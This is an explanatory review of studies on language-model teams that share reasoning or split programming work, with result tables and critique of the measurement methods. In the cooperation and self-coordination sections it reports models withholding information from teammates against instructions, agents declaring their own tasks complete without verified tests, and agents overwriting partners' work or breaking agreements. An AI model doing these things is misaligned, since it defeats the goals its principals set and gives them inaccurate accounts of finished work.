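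In another transcript, the workers divided the problem by method. They had to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Bob multiplied the numbers, got 755,161 and recognised it as 869². Alice suspected a general pattern, tried it on smaller numbers and arrived at

n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) + 1 = (n(n − 3) + 1)².

For n = 31, the right-hand side is (31 × 28 + 1)² = 869². Alice had tested the formula only for n = 4 and n = 5 and had not proved it, so Bob's multiplication was a useful check. But dividing the work this way saves little time, because each worker still has to reach the answer by its own method.

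The workers split problems into parts most clearly in geometry. In one problem, Bob was finding the coordinates of point D while Alice was finding those of point G. In another, Bob noticed that Alice was already calculating the x-coordinate of point A and moved on to point L.

Rodionov and colleagues selected these passages as illustrations, so the passages show that workers sometimes divide a problem this way, but not how often. Several of the divisions were also less spontaneous than they look. Bob switched to point L right after the software inserted its question about redundant work, and the same question came right before Bob took the second case in the problem with 350 numbers. In the example with points D and G, the workers had divided the work before the question appeared.

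### Scoring collaboration

To get beyond single transcripts, Rodionov and colleagues wrote a scale of six levels and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the workers' texts.

| Level | Name | What the workers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No collaboration | They may greet each other, but they work independently. |
| 2 | Initial communication | They exchange information without building on it, and often repeat each other. |
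| 3 | Paying attention | Each refers to the other's ideas one to three times, mostly to check them. They plan or divide work only at the start, if at all. |
| 4 | Regular discussion | Each engages with the other at least four times, and they also plan or divide work after the start. They may still repeat each other often. |
| 5 | Adaptive problem-solving | They rarely duplicate work, divide it almost perfectly and change plans as results come in. |
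| 6 | Optimal collaboration | They understand each other instantly and work as one. |

The test used pairs of workers on LIMO mathematics problems, with three models: QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-8B. In the first condition, the workers could not see each other's text. In the second, they saw only finished steps, and in the third they saw every token as it appeared. GPT-4o read the first 4,096 tokens from each worker, so that longer texts would not have an advantage, and rated each pair three times, with the average taken as the pair's score.

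As expected, workers that could not see each other did not collaborate. Those that saw every token scored significantly higher than those that saw only finished steps. No pair reached level 6, and the published chart of average scores runs only from 1 to 4, so even the best averages were well below the top of the scale.

The comparison between the second and third conditions is the more informative one, because workers in both were told they had a partner and the main difference was how soon they could read the partner's words. The isolated workers ran as in self-consistency, with no mention of a partner, so they differed from the others in both their instructions and what they could see.

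The meaning of a given score is less clear. Rodionov and colleagues describe level 3 as basic task splitting in their main text, but the definition they gave GPT-4o requires hardly any splitting. An average of 3 could therefore come from workers that mostly check each other's results. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends partly on how often the workers refer to each other, which favours pairs that talk more.

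GPT-4o also had no record of the order of events, because the researchers merged all of Alice's paragraphs into one block and all of Bob's into another before scoring. They worried that the judge would otherwise favour texts in many short pieces. The merging makes it hard to tell whether Bob avoided a calculation because Alice was doing it or because he never thought of it.

As a check, Rodionov and colleagues scored 100 texts themselves. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.34, which is very unlikely to be chance but means that one set of scores accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Agreement may be somewhat better across all three conditions, since these 100 texts all came from workers that saw every token and probably differed less from each other. However, the scorers had also invented the method and the scale. GPT-4o's scores are reasonable evidence that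 faster access to a partner's text leads to more interaction, but weak evidence about how well any particular pair divided its work.

### Asking workers to think about each other

Workers can also take different roles without reading each other's text. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl had ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each copy names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

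Suppose the target is 137 and each of the ten copies halves the remaining range each time. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, for totals of 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. They can never reach 137 this way, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. They can only reach it if some copies guess differently from others, for example if seven guess 14 and three guess 13.

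Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups each. The plain prompt gave the rules and recommended halving the range. The second added a persona, a short description of a character with a job and a personality. The third added a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

A statistical model tested whether individual copies consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or adjusted their guesses at different rates. Such differences appeared in more groups with personas than with the plain prompt, and in most groups of all with the third prompt. Riedl also measured how closely the copies' guesses were tied to the group's result, using

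I₃ = I(X₁, X₂, X₃; V),

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the guesses of three copies in one round, each measured from an equal share of the target, and V is the group's error in the next round. A high value means that the three guesses together reveal a lot about what the group will do next. After correction for trends over time, I₃ was around zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third.

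Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of copies into a group with complementary roles. That is a fair reading of the third prompt's effect, but the roles were hardly spontaneous, since the prompt asked each copy to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group" and mentioned guessing higher or lower as possible roles. Every group that got this instruction also had personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction would work alone.

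The groups with the third prompt also did not win significantly more often. In a separate analysis, groups did better when their members were both aligned and complementary, but neither property predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents this as evidence that teams need both. But some of the measures are fragile. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three groups by size instead of two, the third prompt passed one test for complementary behaviour (p = 0.025) and failed another (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data and considers the first test the stricter one.

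Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops of reasoning when trying to reconcile its own search with the group's feedback.

### Are they only imitating teamwork?

Models are trained on many conversations between colleagues, so when a prompt contains two names and a shared task, a line such as "I'll do something else" is a likely continuation whether or not the worker then switches to a different part of the task. The workers might therefore talk like teammates without actually coordinating.

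Some transcripts support this suspicion. In a programming task from Group Think, Thinker 3 claimed the job of calculating students' average scores, then noticed that Thinker 4 had already started on it. Thinker 3 wrote that it would build on Thinker 4's work, but then wrote nearly the same function again, with the same name and comment. Hsu and colleagues present this transcript as an example of workers detecting overlap and switching, but only the detection is visible in it. Yakushev, in the slides *Parallel LLM Inference*, quotes a Hogwild! worker that answered the question about redundant work with "yes, but that's okay".

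The level-4 example that Rodionov and colleagues wrote to illustrate their scale has a similar weakness. Its workers have to decide whether a series of moves can make the numbers at the corners of a cube equal. They praise each other and announce a division of labour, but then both give the same argument, that the total is always odd and eight equal whole numbers have an even total. The level-2 example contains the same argument with less conversation, so a judge that follows the level-4 example could give workers higher scores for being polite.

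Other evidence is harder to explain as imitation of wording. In the same programming task, Thinker 2 planned its code around a data structure called "student_results", a name that Thinker 5 had just introduced. Thinker 2 could not have gotten that name from a generic phrase about teamwork. Bob's move from point A to point L likewise depended on what Alice was actually calculating. Scores also rose when workers could see every token, although both conditions included the instructions to cooperate. This is weaker evidence, because a worker that sees more of its partner's text also has more to comment on.

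The most useful evidence that workers divide a task is the work they do. If Bob writes that Alice is handling the first case and then solves the second, they have divided the work, wherever Bob's phrasing came from. Group Think teams usually covered more of a task than the same number of isolated workers. Polite phrases alone would not produce this gap, which widened with larger budgets, when isolated workers repeat each other more.

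A stricter test would give Alice text that Bob had written about a different problem. If Alice still thanked Bob and announced a division of work, her words would not be evidence of real collaboration. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made this kind of swap in a debate and found little loss of accuracy, but debaters all answer the same question and can do so without each other's messages. Workers that depend on each other's parts should lose much more accuracy.

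An instruction to cooperate can also fail because a model withholds help it could give. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told eight models to maximise the group's revenue in a simulation where agents lose nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate unwillingness to help from inability, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) likewise reports that 13 models, in teams of identical agents without special training, had trouble with coordination itself as well as with the simulated world.

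## Whether sharing partial results produces answers sooner

A team answers sooner than one worker if it reaches the same accuracy in fewer forward passes and the slightly longer time per pass does not cancel out the time saved. Rodionov and colleagues tested this for Hogwild! by stopping the workers after a fixed number of passes and scoring their answer at that point.

A reasoning model stopped in mid-thought often has no answer ready, so the software prompts it for one. It adds a sentence, in the model's voice, saying that time is short, followed by the opening of an answer box. The model can then use everything the workers have written to generate an answer of up to 16 tokens for a number, 64 for a formula or 1,024 for a program. These tokens do not count towards the budget. QwQ-32B almost always returned the answer if it was already in the text, and otherwise guessed or gave up. Scores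 at small budgets therefore mostly reflect how often at least one worker has found the answer in time.

### Equal numbers of passes

Rodionov and colleagues first tested whether the rearranged cache disrupts the model's reasoning. They made 128 sets of five GSM8K questions and measured the share of questions in each set that QwQ-32B answered correctly. Two workers can divide a set by taking different questions. The Hogwild! workers did better than a single worker, as did Skeleton-of-Thought, which could answer all five questions in parallel.

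The main test used the 817 LIMO problems, which usually have no obvious way to be split. Rodionov and colleagues again compared Hogwild! with a lone worker, with Skeleton-of-Thought and with isolated workers that each solved the whole problem. Because two workers cannot form a majority, the model read both isolated solutions before giving a final answer, which also worked better than voting. Skeleton-of-Thought could not solve these problems by itself, so the researchers let the model read the finished parts and continue reasoning.

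For the same number of passes, two Hogwild! workers were more accurate than one, and teams of three and four were more accurate still. Isolated workers also beat the lone worker but did not outperform the team. Skeleton-of-Thought gained a little at small budgets. A single worker with the Hogwild! prompt did no better than an ordinary run, so the prompt does not explain the team's advantage. The comparison with isolated workers suggests that reading each other's text helped beyond the benefit of a second attempt. The results appear only as curves, so the exact size of that gain is hard to state.

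With the optimised software and a compressed version of QwQ-32B, two workers were also more accurate on LIMO than one worker after the same elapsed time.

Rodionov and colleagues saw similar improvements on 279 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, averaged over eight runs, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where they ran Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 ten times each. On LiveCodeBench, the isolated workers did unexpectedly well, but they always received 1,024 extra tokens for a final program, whereas the lone worker and the Hogwild! team received them only if they had not produced an answer. The team's advantage grew when it always got the extra tokens too, but the published scores use the stricter rule, so they are a poor guide to whether shared reading helps with programming.

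### Longer budgets

OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and physics. The table gives QwQ-32B's scores on 675 mathematics problems and 236 physics problems.

| Passes | Mathematics, one worker | Mathematics, two workers | Physics, one worker | Physics, two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 40.89% | 52.0% | 22.89% | 27.12% |
| 4,096 | 57.0% | 60.89% | 26.0% | 33.20% |
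| 6,144 | 63.11% | 64.15% | 29.75% | 35.73% |
| 8,192 | 65.33% | 66.52% | 31.44% | 38.09% |
| 12,288 | 69.78% | 70.81% | 34.17% | 38.67% |
| 16,384 | 74.81% | 75.26% | 36.12% | 39.03% |

In mathematics, the team solved 75 more problems than the lone worker after 2,048 passes, but only three more after 16,384. The speedup also shrinks as the number of passes grows. Based on interpolation between the rows, the lone worker would need about 3,500 passes to match the team's score at 2,048, and about 5,400 to match its score at 4,096. To match the team's score at 12,288, it would need about 13,100, or 7% more. A pass with two workers takes about 7% longer, so the team would save hardly any time at this budget.

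The lone worker still improved by five points between 12,288 and 16,384 passes, so the lead did not shrink for lack of room to improve. The problems that remain at that stage may be long chains of steps that are hard to divide. The length of the shared text may also matter, since two workers with 16,384 tokens each have to read a combined 32,768. Rodionov and colleagues name longer contexts as a weakness of the method, but they did not test which explanation is right.

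The team's lead lasted longer in physics. It peaked at about seven points at 4,096 passes and was still almost three points at 16,384. Even with 16,384 passes, the lone worker did not reach the score the team had at 8,192. Neither half of the table includes two isolated workers, so part of the lead may come from having two attempts.

### Equal numbers of tokens

A team of two writes twice as many tokens as a lone worker in the same number of passes. Rodionov and colleagues do not compare the two at equal token totals, but their OlympiadBench scores make the comparison possible. The next table pairs each team score with the lone worker's score at twice the number of passes.

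| Total tokens | Mathematics, two workers | Mathematics, one worker | Physics, two workers | Physics, one worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 52.0% | 57.0% | 27.12% | 26.0% |
| 8,192 | 60.89% | 65.33% | 33.20% | 31.44% |
| 12,288 | 64.15% | 69.78% | 35.73% | 34.17% |
| 16,384 | 66.52% | 74.81% | 38.09% | 36.12% |

In mathematics, the single worker solves more problems than the team in every comparison, by 30 to 56 out of 675. The team does better in every physics comparison, but only by about three to five problems out of 236, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four rows also reuse the same problems, so they are not independent confirmations.

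The two subjects differ mainly in how much a lone worker gains from writing for longer. Raising its budget from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens added 16 points in mathematics but only three in physics. Adding a second worker instead brought gains of 11 points in mathematics and four in physics. A second worker is therefore a reasonable use of tokens only when a lone worker would gain little from longer reasoning.

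On these mathematics problems, one long run is better for anyone who pays by the token, but two workers can score higher when time is limited. On the L40S card, QwQ-32B took 207 seconds to write 4,096 tokens with one worker and 115 seconds with two. The lone worker scored 57% and the team scored 52%. If the lone worker had stopped after 115 seconds, it would have written about 2,270 tokens and, by interpolation, scored about 43%.

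These totals count only what the workers write. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, also charge each worker for what it reads. They consider debaters with a fixed window of W tokens for reading and writing together. If the question takes q tokens, each of the n − 1 messages from other debaters takes m, and fixed overhead takes c, the space left for reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c.

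Reading other debaters' messages leaves each debater less room to reason. With a 2,000-token window, a 200-token question, 300-token messages and no overhead, each debater has 1,500 tokens left for reasoning in a group of two, but only 600 in a group of five. In 980 comparisons across five models and four tasks, a vote among workers that didn't communicate matched or beat debate 93% of the time. Debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5% of comparisons and did worst with small windows.

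This looks like the opposite of the OlympiadBench mathematics results, where the team's lead was largest at small budgets. The experiments differ in which tokens they count against the budget and in what they compare the team with. A Hogwild! worker can read its partner's text without using any of its own 2,048 tokens, and the table compares the team with one worker instead of two isolated ones. Nguyen and colleagues' way of counting is appropriate when context window space is scarce, as it may be with six workers in one cache. It is less suitable for measuring delay, because reading stored keys and values takes little time compared with writing.

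### How much of a task the workers cover

Hsu and colleagues measured Group Think by coverage, the share of a task that the workers have completed between them after writing a given number of tokens each. For a list of L items,

coverage = min(1, number of distinct items ÷ L).

If five workers have named 60 different animals and the task asks for 100, the coverage is 0.6, no matter who named which.

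The list experiments ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten prompts, including the one for boys' names. At first, N workers covered the list about N times as fast as one. The speedup fell as the list filled up, but larger teams always finished sooner. If four workers are four times as fast, they write about as many tokens in total as one worker would, so the early speedup required almost no extra tokens.

The second task was to find the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a network of five nodes, using the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. The algorithm keeps a table D of the shortest distances found so far and checks whether a detour through some node k would be shorter:

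D[i][j] = min(D[i][j], D[i][k] + D[k][j]).

In one of the networks, node 2 has no direct connection to node 1. But the connections from 2 to 0 and from 0 to 1 have lengths 2 and 4, so going through node 0 gives a distance of 6. The table has 25 entries, and for a given k, no update depends on another, so the workers can divide the entries however they like. Coverage is the share of entries they have got right.

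With Llama 3.3 70B, four workers each wrote half as many tokens as a lone worker before finishing. This is a useful reduction in delay, but the team wrote about twice as many tokens in total. Larger teams were faster still, though Hsu and colleagues suspect that five nodes are too little work for teams of that size.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the multi-part problems for the programming task, including the one about students' scores. Coverage was the share of parts that the workers had written correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1. A single Llama 3.1 8B instance levelled off far from a complete solution, while teams of four or more came close to completing the problems.

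Coverage makes teamwork look somewhat easier than it is. A correct function counts wherever it appears in the workers' text, even if it does not work with the functions other workers wrote. Coverage also leaves out the last step of Group Think, in which the model reads all the text and writes a single answer. This step is simple when the answer is a list but can be difficult when it is a program.

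Hsu and colleagues also compared the teams with the same number of isolated workers. At small budgets the two did about equally well, which the researchers attribute to the tokens that the teams use to coordinate. The teams did better only with more workers or tokens, when isolated workers repeated each other more.

The benefit comes late because isolated workers produce few duplicates at first. Suppose four of them choose names at random from the same 200, and none repeats its own. When each has listed 10, they will have about 37 different names out of 40, so sharing could prevent only about three duplicates. When each has listed 30, they will have about 96 different names out of 120. Four workers that divided the names perfectly would have 100 after listing 25 each. Real models favour common names, so the duplicates would probably start earlier, but the pattern would be similar.

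The early N-fold speedup is weak evidence of cooperation, because isolated workers speed up nearly as much at that stage. The later gap is better evidence, but it comes from tasks that are easy to divide. LIMO and OlympiadBench are closer to the problems people use reasoning models for.

### Model size and team size

On LIMO, Hogwild! improved the results of QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) and Qwen3-8B. It did not work for Qwen3-1.7B, which strayed from the problem. Rodionov and colleagues report that larger models generally did better, but they warn against concluding that larger models are better at cooperating. A larger model might, for example, handle a long prompt and an unfamiliar arrangement of text better.

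A capable model can also waste the extra tokens. On the physics problems, a team of two Qwen3-14B workers stopped improving after about 4,096 passes. Rodionov and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the workers were still reasoning coherently but had begun to overthink, correcting some wrong answers but replacing some right ones with mistakes. Stopping once the workers agree might help, since the forced answer came only at the end of the budget.

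Adding workers also helps only up to a point. On LIMO, six QwQ-32B workers levelled off below smaller teams. By 8,192 passes, six workers have put 49,152 tokens into their shared context, and Rodionov and colleagues had not used YaRN, which adapts a model to longer texts than it was trained on. A larger team might therefore do better with a model built for longer contexts.

### Tests by other researchers

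Cesa and colleagues report the least favourable results for Hogwild!, from tests on two small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. Besides the losses on MATH-500, they found lower scores on three sets of competition problems. With a vote over four answers, the larger model's score fell from 25.7% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 26.1% to 21.1% on AIME 2025, and from 70.2% to 58.0% on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

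The average accuracy of single answers fell much further. On MATH-500, it fell from 77.2% to 28.7% for the larger model and from 66.3% to 42.4% for the smaller one. The scoring may explain part of this drop. Cesa and colleagues took the last boxed answer from each worker's text, so a worker that left the final answer to its partner, or ran out of its 4,096 tokens, would score nothing. Rodionov and colleagues would have combined the texts and forced an answer. The drop in vote accuracy is harder to explain this way, because votes exclude texts without an answer.

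These small models may be unable to follow the prompt or finish within the budget. The outside test still shows that the method does not work with every reasoning model, so a user should compare it with separate runs of the same model before relying on it.

All of these shared-cache results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models might divide problems better, but a newer model working alone would also solve many of these problems quickly, leaving less time to save. Some later research has turned to training. Cesa and colleagues trained models to read parallel texts, and *Octopus* (2026), which cites Hogwild!, uses reinforcement learning.

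*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) keeps the models unchanged but replaces the continuous sharing of text with occasional summaries. Each worker tries to solve the whole problem. At regular intervals it writes a summary of up to 256 tokens and receives a few from other workers. This raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.4% to 72.0%, with about the same number of tokens per answer.

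The summaries helped most when a worker had started badly. In one test, the model had to continue from the first 15% of a wrong solution. This reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 20 points without summaries and by about eight with them. A worker that starts with a wrong approach can evidently use a partner's results to abandon it.

When all the workers' answers are available, a vote among them achieves much of the same effect as sharing summaries, without communication. On three sets of mathematics problems, summaries raised the same model's average accuracy for a single answer from 53.3% to 60.9%. But a vote among 32 isolated workers already scored 66.7%, and summaries raised that only to 67.8%, or one more correct problem out of 70.

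Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, tested a similar idea with 8 to 128 workers and two Qwen3 models. Every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short findings from each worker's text, such as an intermediate result or a failed approach. The software removes duplicates and adds the rest to every worker's prompt. On recent AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, workers that shared findings were more accurate than isolated workers after the same elapsed time. Sharing improved majority votes as well as single answers, so its benefit was not limited to fixing errors that a vote would have overridden anyway.

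In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues collected findings from earlier runs and gave new workers a random fifth of them at the start. The average solution length fell from 26,714 tokens to 16,805. A working team would save less, because it would also have to spend time producing the findings.

Workers were more accurate when they explored alone before sharing. With 64 Qwen3-4B workers on the 2024 HMMT problems, average accuracy was 53.1% when they shared from the beginning and 58.4% when they began sharing after the rate of new findings had dropped below 40% of its initial level. A threshold of 30%, which delayed sharing further, gave only 53.9%. Wang and colleagues think that workers who share too early settle on the same approach before they have explored enough others.

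In Hogwild!, by contrast, early access to a partner's text helped, probably because workers have to agree on how to divide a problem before they can share it. When 64 workers each attempt the whole problem, it helps if they start in different ways, and reading the same findings at the start removes that variety.

The gain in time also required more computation. Wang and colleagues found that their workers wrote fewer tokens than isolated ones but needed more arithmetic to reach the same accuracy. Each time the software adds findings to the prompt, the model may have to reprocess the text that follows them, although a shared cache largely avoids this.

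## Splitting programming work through messages and claimed tasks

Agents on a large programming project usually work less closely together than workers that share a cache. Each agent has its own history, often has its own copy of the files, and may run for hours. It learns what the others are doing from messages, the code they deliver, and a list of who has taken which task.

The code sits in a repository, a store that keeps every version of the files. With Git, the most widely used software for this, an agent edits its own copy and then pushes the changes to a shared one. When two agents have changed different files, or separate parts of the same file, Git can combine their work automatically. When they have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and one of the agents has to resolve it. Git compares only text, though. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call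 to the old name in a different file, the changes merge without a conflict but the program breaks.

Agents can avoid some of these clashes by claiming tasks before they start. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes teams whose members take tasks from a shared queue, work on them alone and signal when they have finished. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used text files to manage the claims. Before starting work, each of the 16 agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a file such as parse_if_statement.txt or codegen_function_definition.txt into a folder called current_tasks. Git rejects a push that leaves out the latest shared changes, so if two agents try to claim the same task, the slower one has to fetch those changes first. It then finds the other agent's file and picks a different task. When an agent finishes, it merges the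 others' changes into its copy, pushes the result and deletes its file.

Such a file is a lock that keeps other agents out of a task until its owner finishes. It works only if both agents would give the task the same name, and it doesn't help agents decide how to divide a project.

### How far a job can be divided

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how much programming teams gain from extra agents. They treat a team as a distributed system, a set of computers that exchange messages while working on one job, because engineers have studied the drawbacks of such systems for decades. The measurements come from a March 2026 preprint, and PNAS published the study that November.

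Their main prediction rests on Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and limits how much faster several workers can finish a fixed job. Suppose that a fraction p of a lone worker's time goes on work that others could share, and that the rest has to happen in sequence. Then s workers are faster by a factor of at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

When p is 0.5, five workers need 0.5 of the original time for the sequential half and 0.1 for the shared half. They finish in 0.6 of the time, or 1.67 times as fast, and no number of workers could be more than twice as fast as one. The formula leaves out communication, so a real team should be somewhat slower than this.

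In the experiment, a team had to write 20 short Python functions, each in its own file with an exact specification and tests. The functions made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program that draws SVG images. Some functions depend on others. In the mathematics library, for example, the variance function calls the mean function, which calls the one that adds up a list. Mieczkowski and colleagues varied the length of this chain and left the remaining functions independent. The last column of the table shows what five agents could theoretically achieve with the best possible assignment if all 20 functions took equally long.

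| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | p | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Best possible assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The two limits differ because Amdahl's formula assumes the other agents wait during the sequential part, but here one agent can work through the chain while the others write the independent functions.

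The formula seems to fit the experiment anyway, because the software gave the whole chain to one agent and dealt out the other functions in turn. In one mixed run with Gemini, the agent Dev1 had the chain and at least two independent functions, while a teammate with nothing left to do kept offering to take over some of Dev1's work. If each of five agents gets two of the ten independent functions, the owner of the chain has to write 12 of the 20 functions. The team can then be at most 20/12 = 1.67 times as fast as one agent, which matches Amdahl's figure. Giving the chain's owner fewer independent functions would have raised this limit.

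Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each combination of team, job and version ran five times. The agents worked in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent received the list of tasks with their status and owners. They then replied at the same time, and could each edit files, run the tests, mark a task as complete or write to their teammates.

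When tasks were preassigned, extra agents sped up the highly parallel jobs the most, the mixed jobs less, and the highly serial jobs hardly at all. Amdahl's law predicts this order, but independent functions would be expected to be the easiest to share anyway. The size of the gain is a stricter test. Mieczkowski and colleagues report a speedup of 2.19 on the highly parallel jobs, significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law. That figure appears to pool different team sizes, for which the limit ranges from 1.82 with two agents to 3.57 with five. Most of the shortfall came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and Claude's results alone were not significantly below the limit.

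Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), an entry on a website that scores new research, notes that the PNAS abstract states the scaling laws more firmly than the preprint does. The preprint's more cautious wording seems justified, because the researchers tested only small jobs whose dependencies they had fixed in advance. On a real project, an agent often discovers halfway through that its part depends on someone else's.

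### When agents choose their own tasks

Teams did much worse in a second experiment, where the agents had to claim tasks for themselves. Claiming tasks should have helped, since the idle teammate in the Gemini run could have taken Dev1's spare functions.

| Median | Preassigned | Self-coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |
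| Growth in token use minus speedup | 0.02 | 1.17 |

A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-coordinating team took about 14% longer than a single agent. This slightly understates the slowdown, because the comparison leaves out the slowest attempts. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that exceeded the limit on rounds, up to two more times, and excluded those that still did not finish. Only self-coordinating teams needed retries: 60 with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and five with Gemini.

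Mieczkowski and colleagues trace the failed tests to three kinds of conflict. The first is simultaneous writing, when two or more agents edit the same file in the same round and one agent's edit silently overwrites another's. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task, a function that formats numbers, in the opening round. One announced that it would round to two decimal places, and another to three. Each agent had seen a list in which the task was still free, and none could see the others' claims until the round ended.

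The software did lock each file while an agent was writing to it, but presumably this only made the agents take turns. The next agent to get the lock could still replace everything the first one wrote, so locking each task before an agent started on it, as Carlini did, would have been more useful.

The second kind is a rewrite, in which an agent replaces a file that a teammate finished in an earlier round. Identical models can easily make this mistake, because any of them could have written the file and may see a reason to write it differently.

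In the third kind, an agent starts on a function before the functions it depends on exist. The software did not let agents claim such tasks, but they could evidently write the code anyway. In a run with four Claude agents, Dev3 reported in 13 consecutive rounds that the code for tasks 6 to 16 was written and passed its tests, but that task 5 was still blocking progress. The message lists Dev3 as the owner of task 5, so if the transcript is labelled correctly, Dev3 was waiting for a task it had claimed itself.

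The experiment does not show how good the finished programs were. Agents can repair code after tests fail in the middle of a run, so those failures do not mean that the final program was worse. Agents also declared their own tasks complete, and the software did not check that the tests passed, so the times measure how soon a team said it was finished.

Self-coordinating teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. Five agents form ten pairs, whereas a leader among the five would need only four links. Self-coordinating teams also had more idle rounds, in which an agent wrote something but completed no task.

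Preassigned teams also sent unproductive messages. In the mixed run where Dev1 had too much to do, 45% of all replies achieved nothing. One teammate reported being idle, congratulated Dev1 on finishing tasks and finally promised to cheer from the sidelines.

Self-coordinating teams were held up less by stragglers, agents that take much longer than the others and keep them waiting. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the gap between the slowest response in a round and the average one, and it was 1.22 seconds smaller at the median when agents chose their own tasks. They attribute this to fast agents picking up work that slow ones had not finished, but the measure only compares response times within a round, so it does not show how often that happened. In preassigned teams the gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones, which is consistent with the owner of a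 long chain keeping everyone else waiting. The self-coordinating teams lost more time to conflicts and discussion than they saved by reducing these delays.

To compare cost with benefit, the researchers divided each team's token use by that of a single agent and subtracted the speedup. A team that uses three times the tokens and finishes three times as fast scores zero. Preassigned teams came close to this at the median, but the figure hides the serial jobs, where they used 5.83 times the tokens on average for a speedup of 1.13. Every agent gets a prompt in every round, whether or not it has anything to do, and its history keeps growing. For self-coordinating teams, token use rose with team size while speedup did not. (Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three to ten times the tokens of a single agent as typical for its own tests.)

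The dependencies in jobs like these were known from the start, so it makes sense to let a program or a person hand out the tasks. This may not apply to work whose parts become clear only as it proceeds, as in some of the Hogwild! mathematics problems.

### Two features in the same code

Preassignment worked fairly well in those experiments partly because the functions hardly depended on each other. Each had its own file, and the specification defined its name, inputs and behaviour, so the agents had little to agree on. In *CooperBench*, by contrast, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks that affect the same code.

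Their benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same version of a program. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code, which its partner cannot see. It can take up to 100 actions and message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. Software then merges the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial differences such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The researchers had written a joint solution for each group of features, so they knew that the features were compatible.

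Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, while a single agent that implemented both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues measured success but not speed, and a pair may well finish sooner. But a pair that took half the time and succeeded half as often would complete the same number of tasks per hour as the single agent, using twice as many agents.

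In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline is unavoidable if each extra agent brings an extra feature, because all the features have to work. If features failed independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The measured rates were well below these, which suggests coordination also became harder.

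The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but they did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not communicate. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Runs without conflicts also contained more exact references to lines and files. Conflicts were more common when agents asked many questions relative to the number of plans they sent, perhaps because an agent asks more when it is already having difficulty.

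Khatua and colleagues explain the mixed result by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Two agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing that one will edit lines 50 to 80 and the other lines 100 to 120. In one case, a pair avoided a conflict this way but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, so the merged program failed its tests.

### Why promises failed

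The researchers read 50 runs in which pairs failed and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent did not take into account what it had been told about its partner's work. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or the two never made an agreement that either could check. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an agent not answering a direct question about which approach to take.

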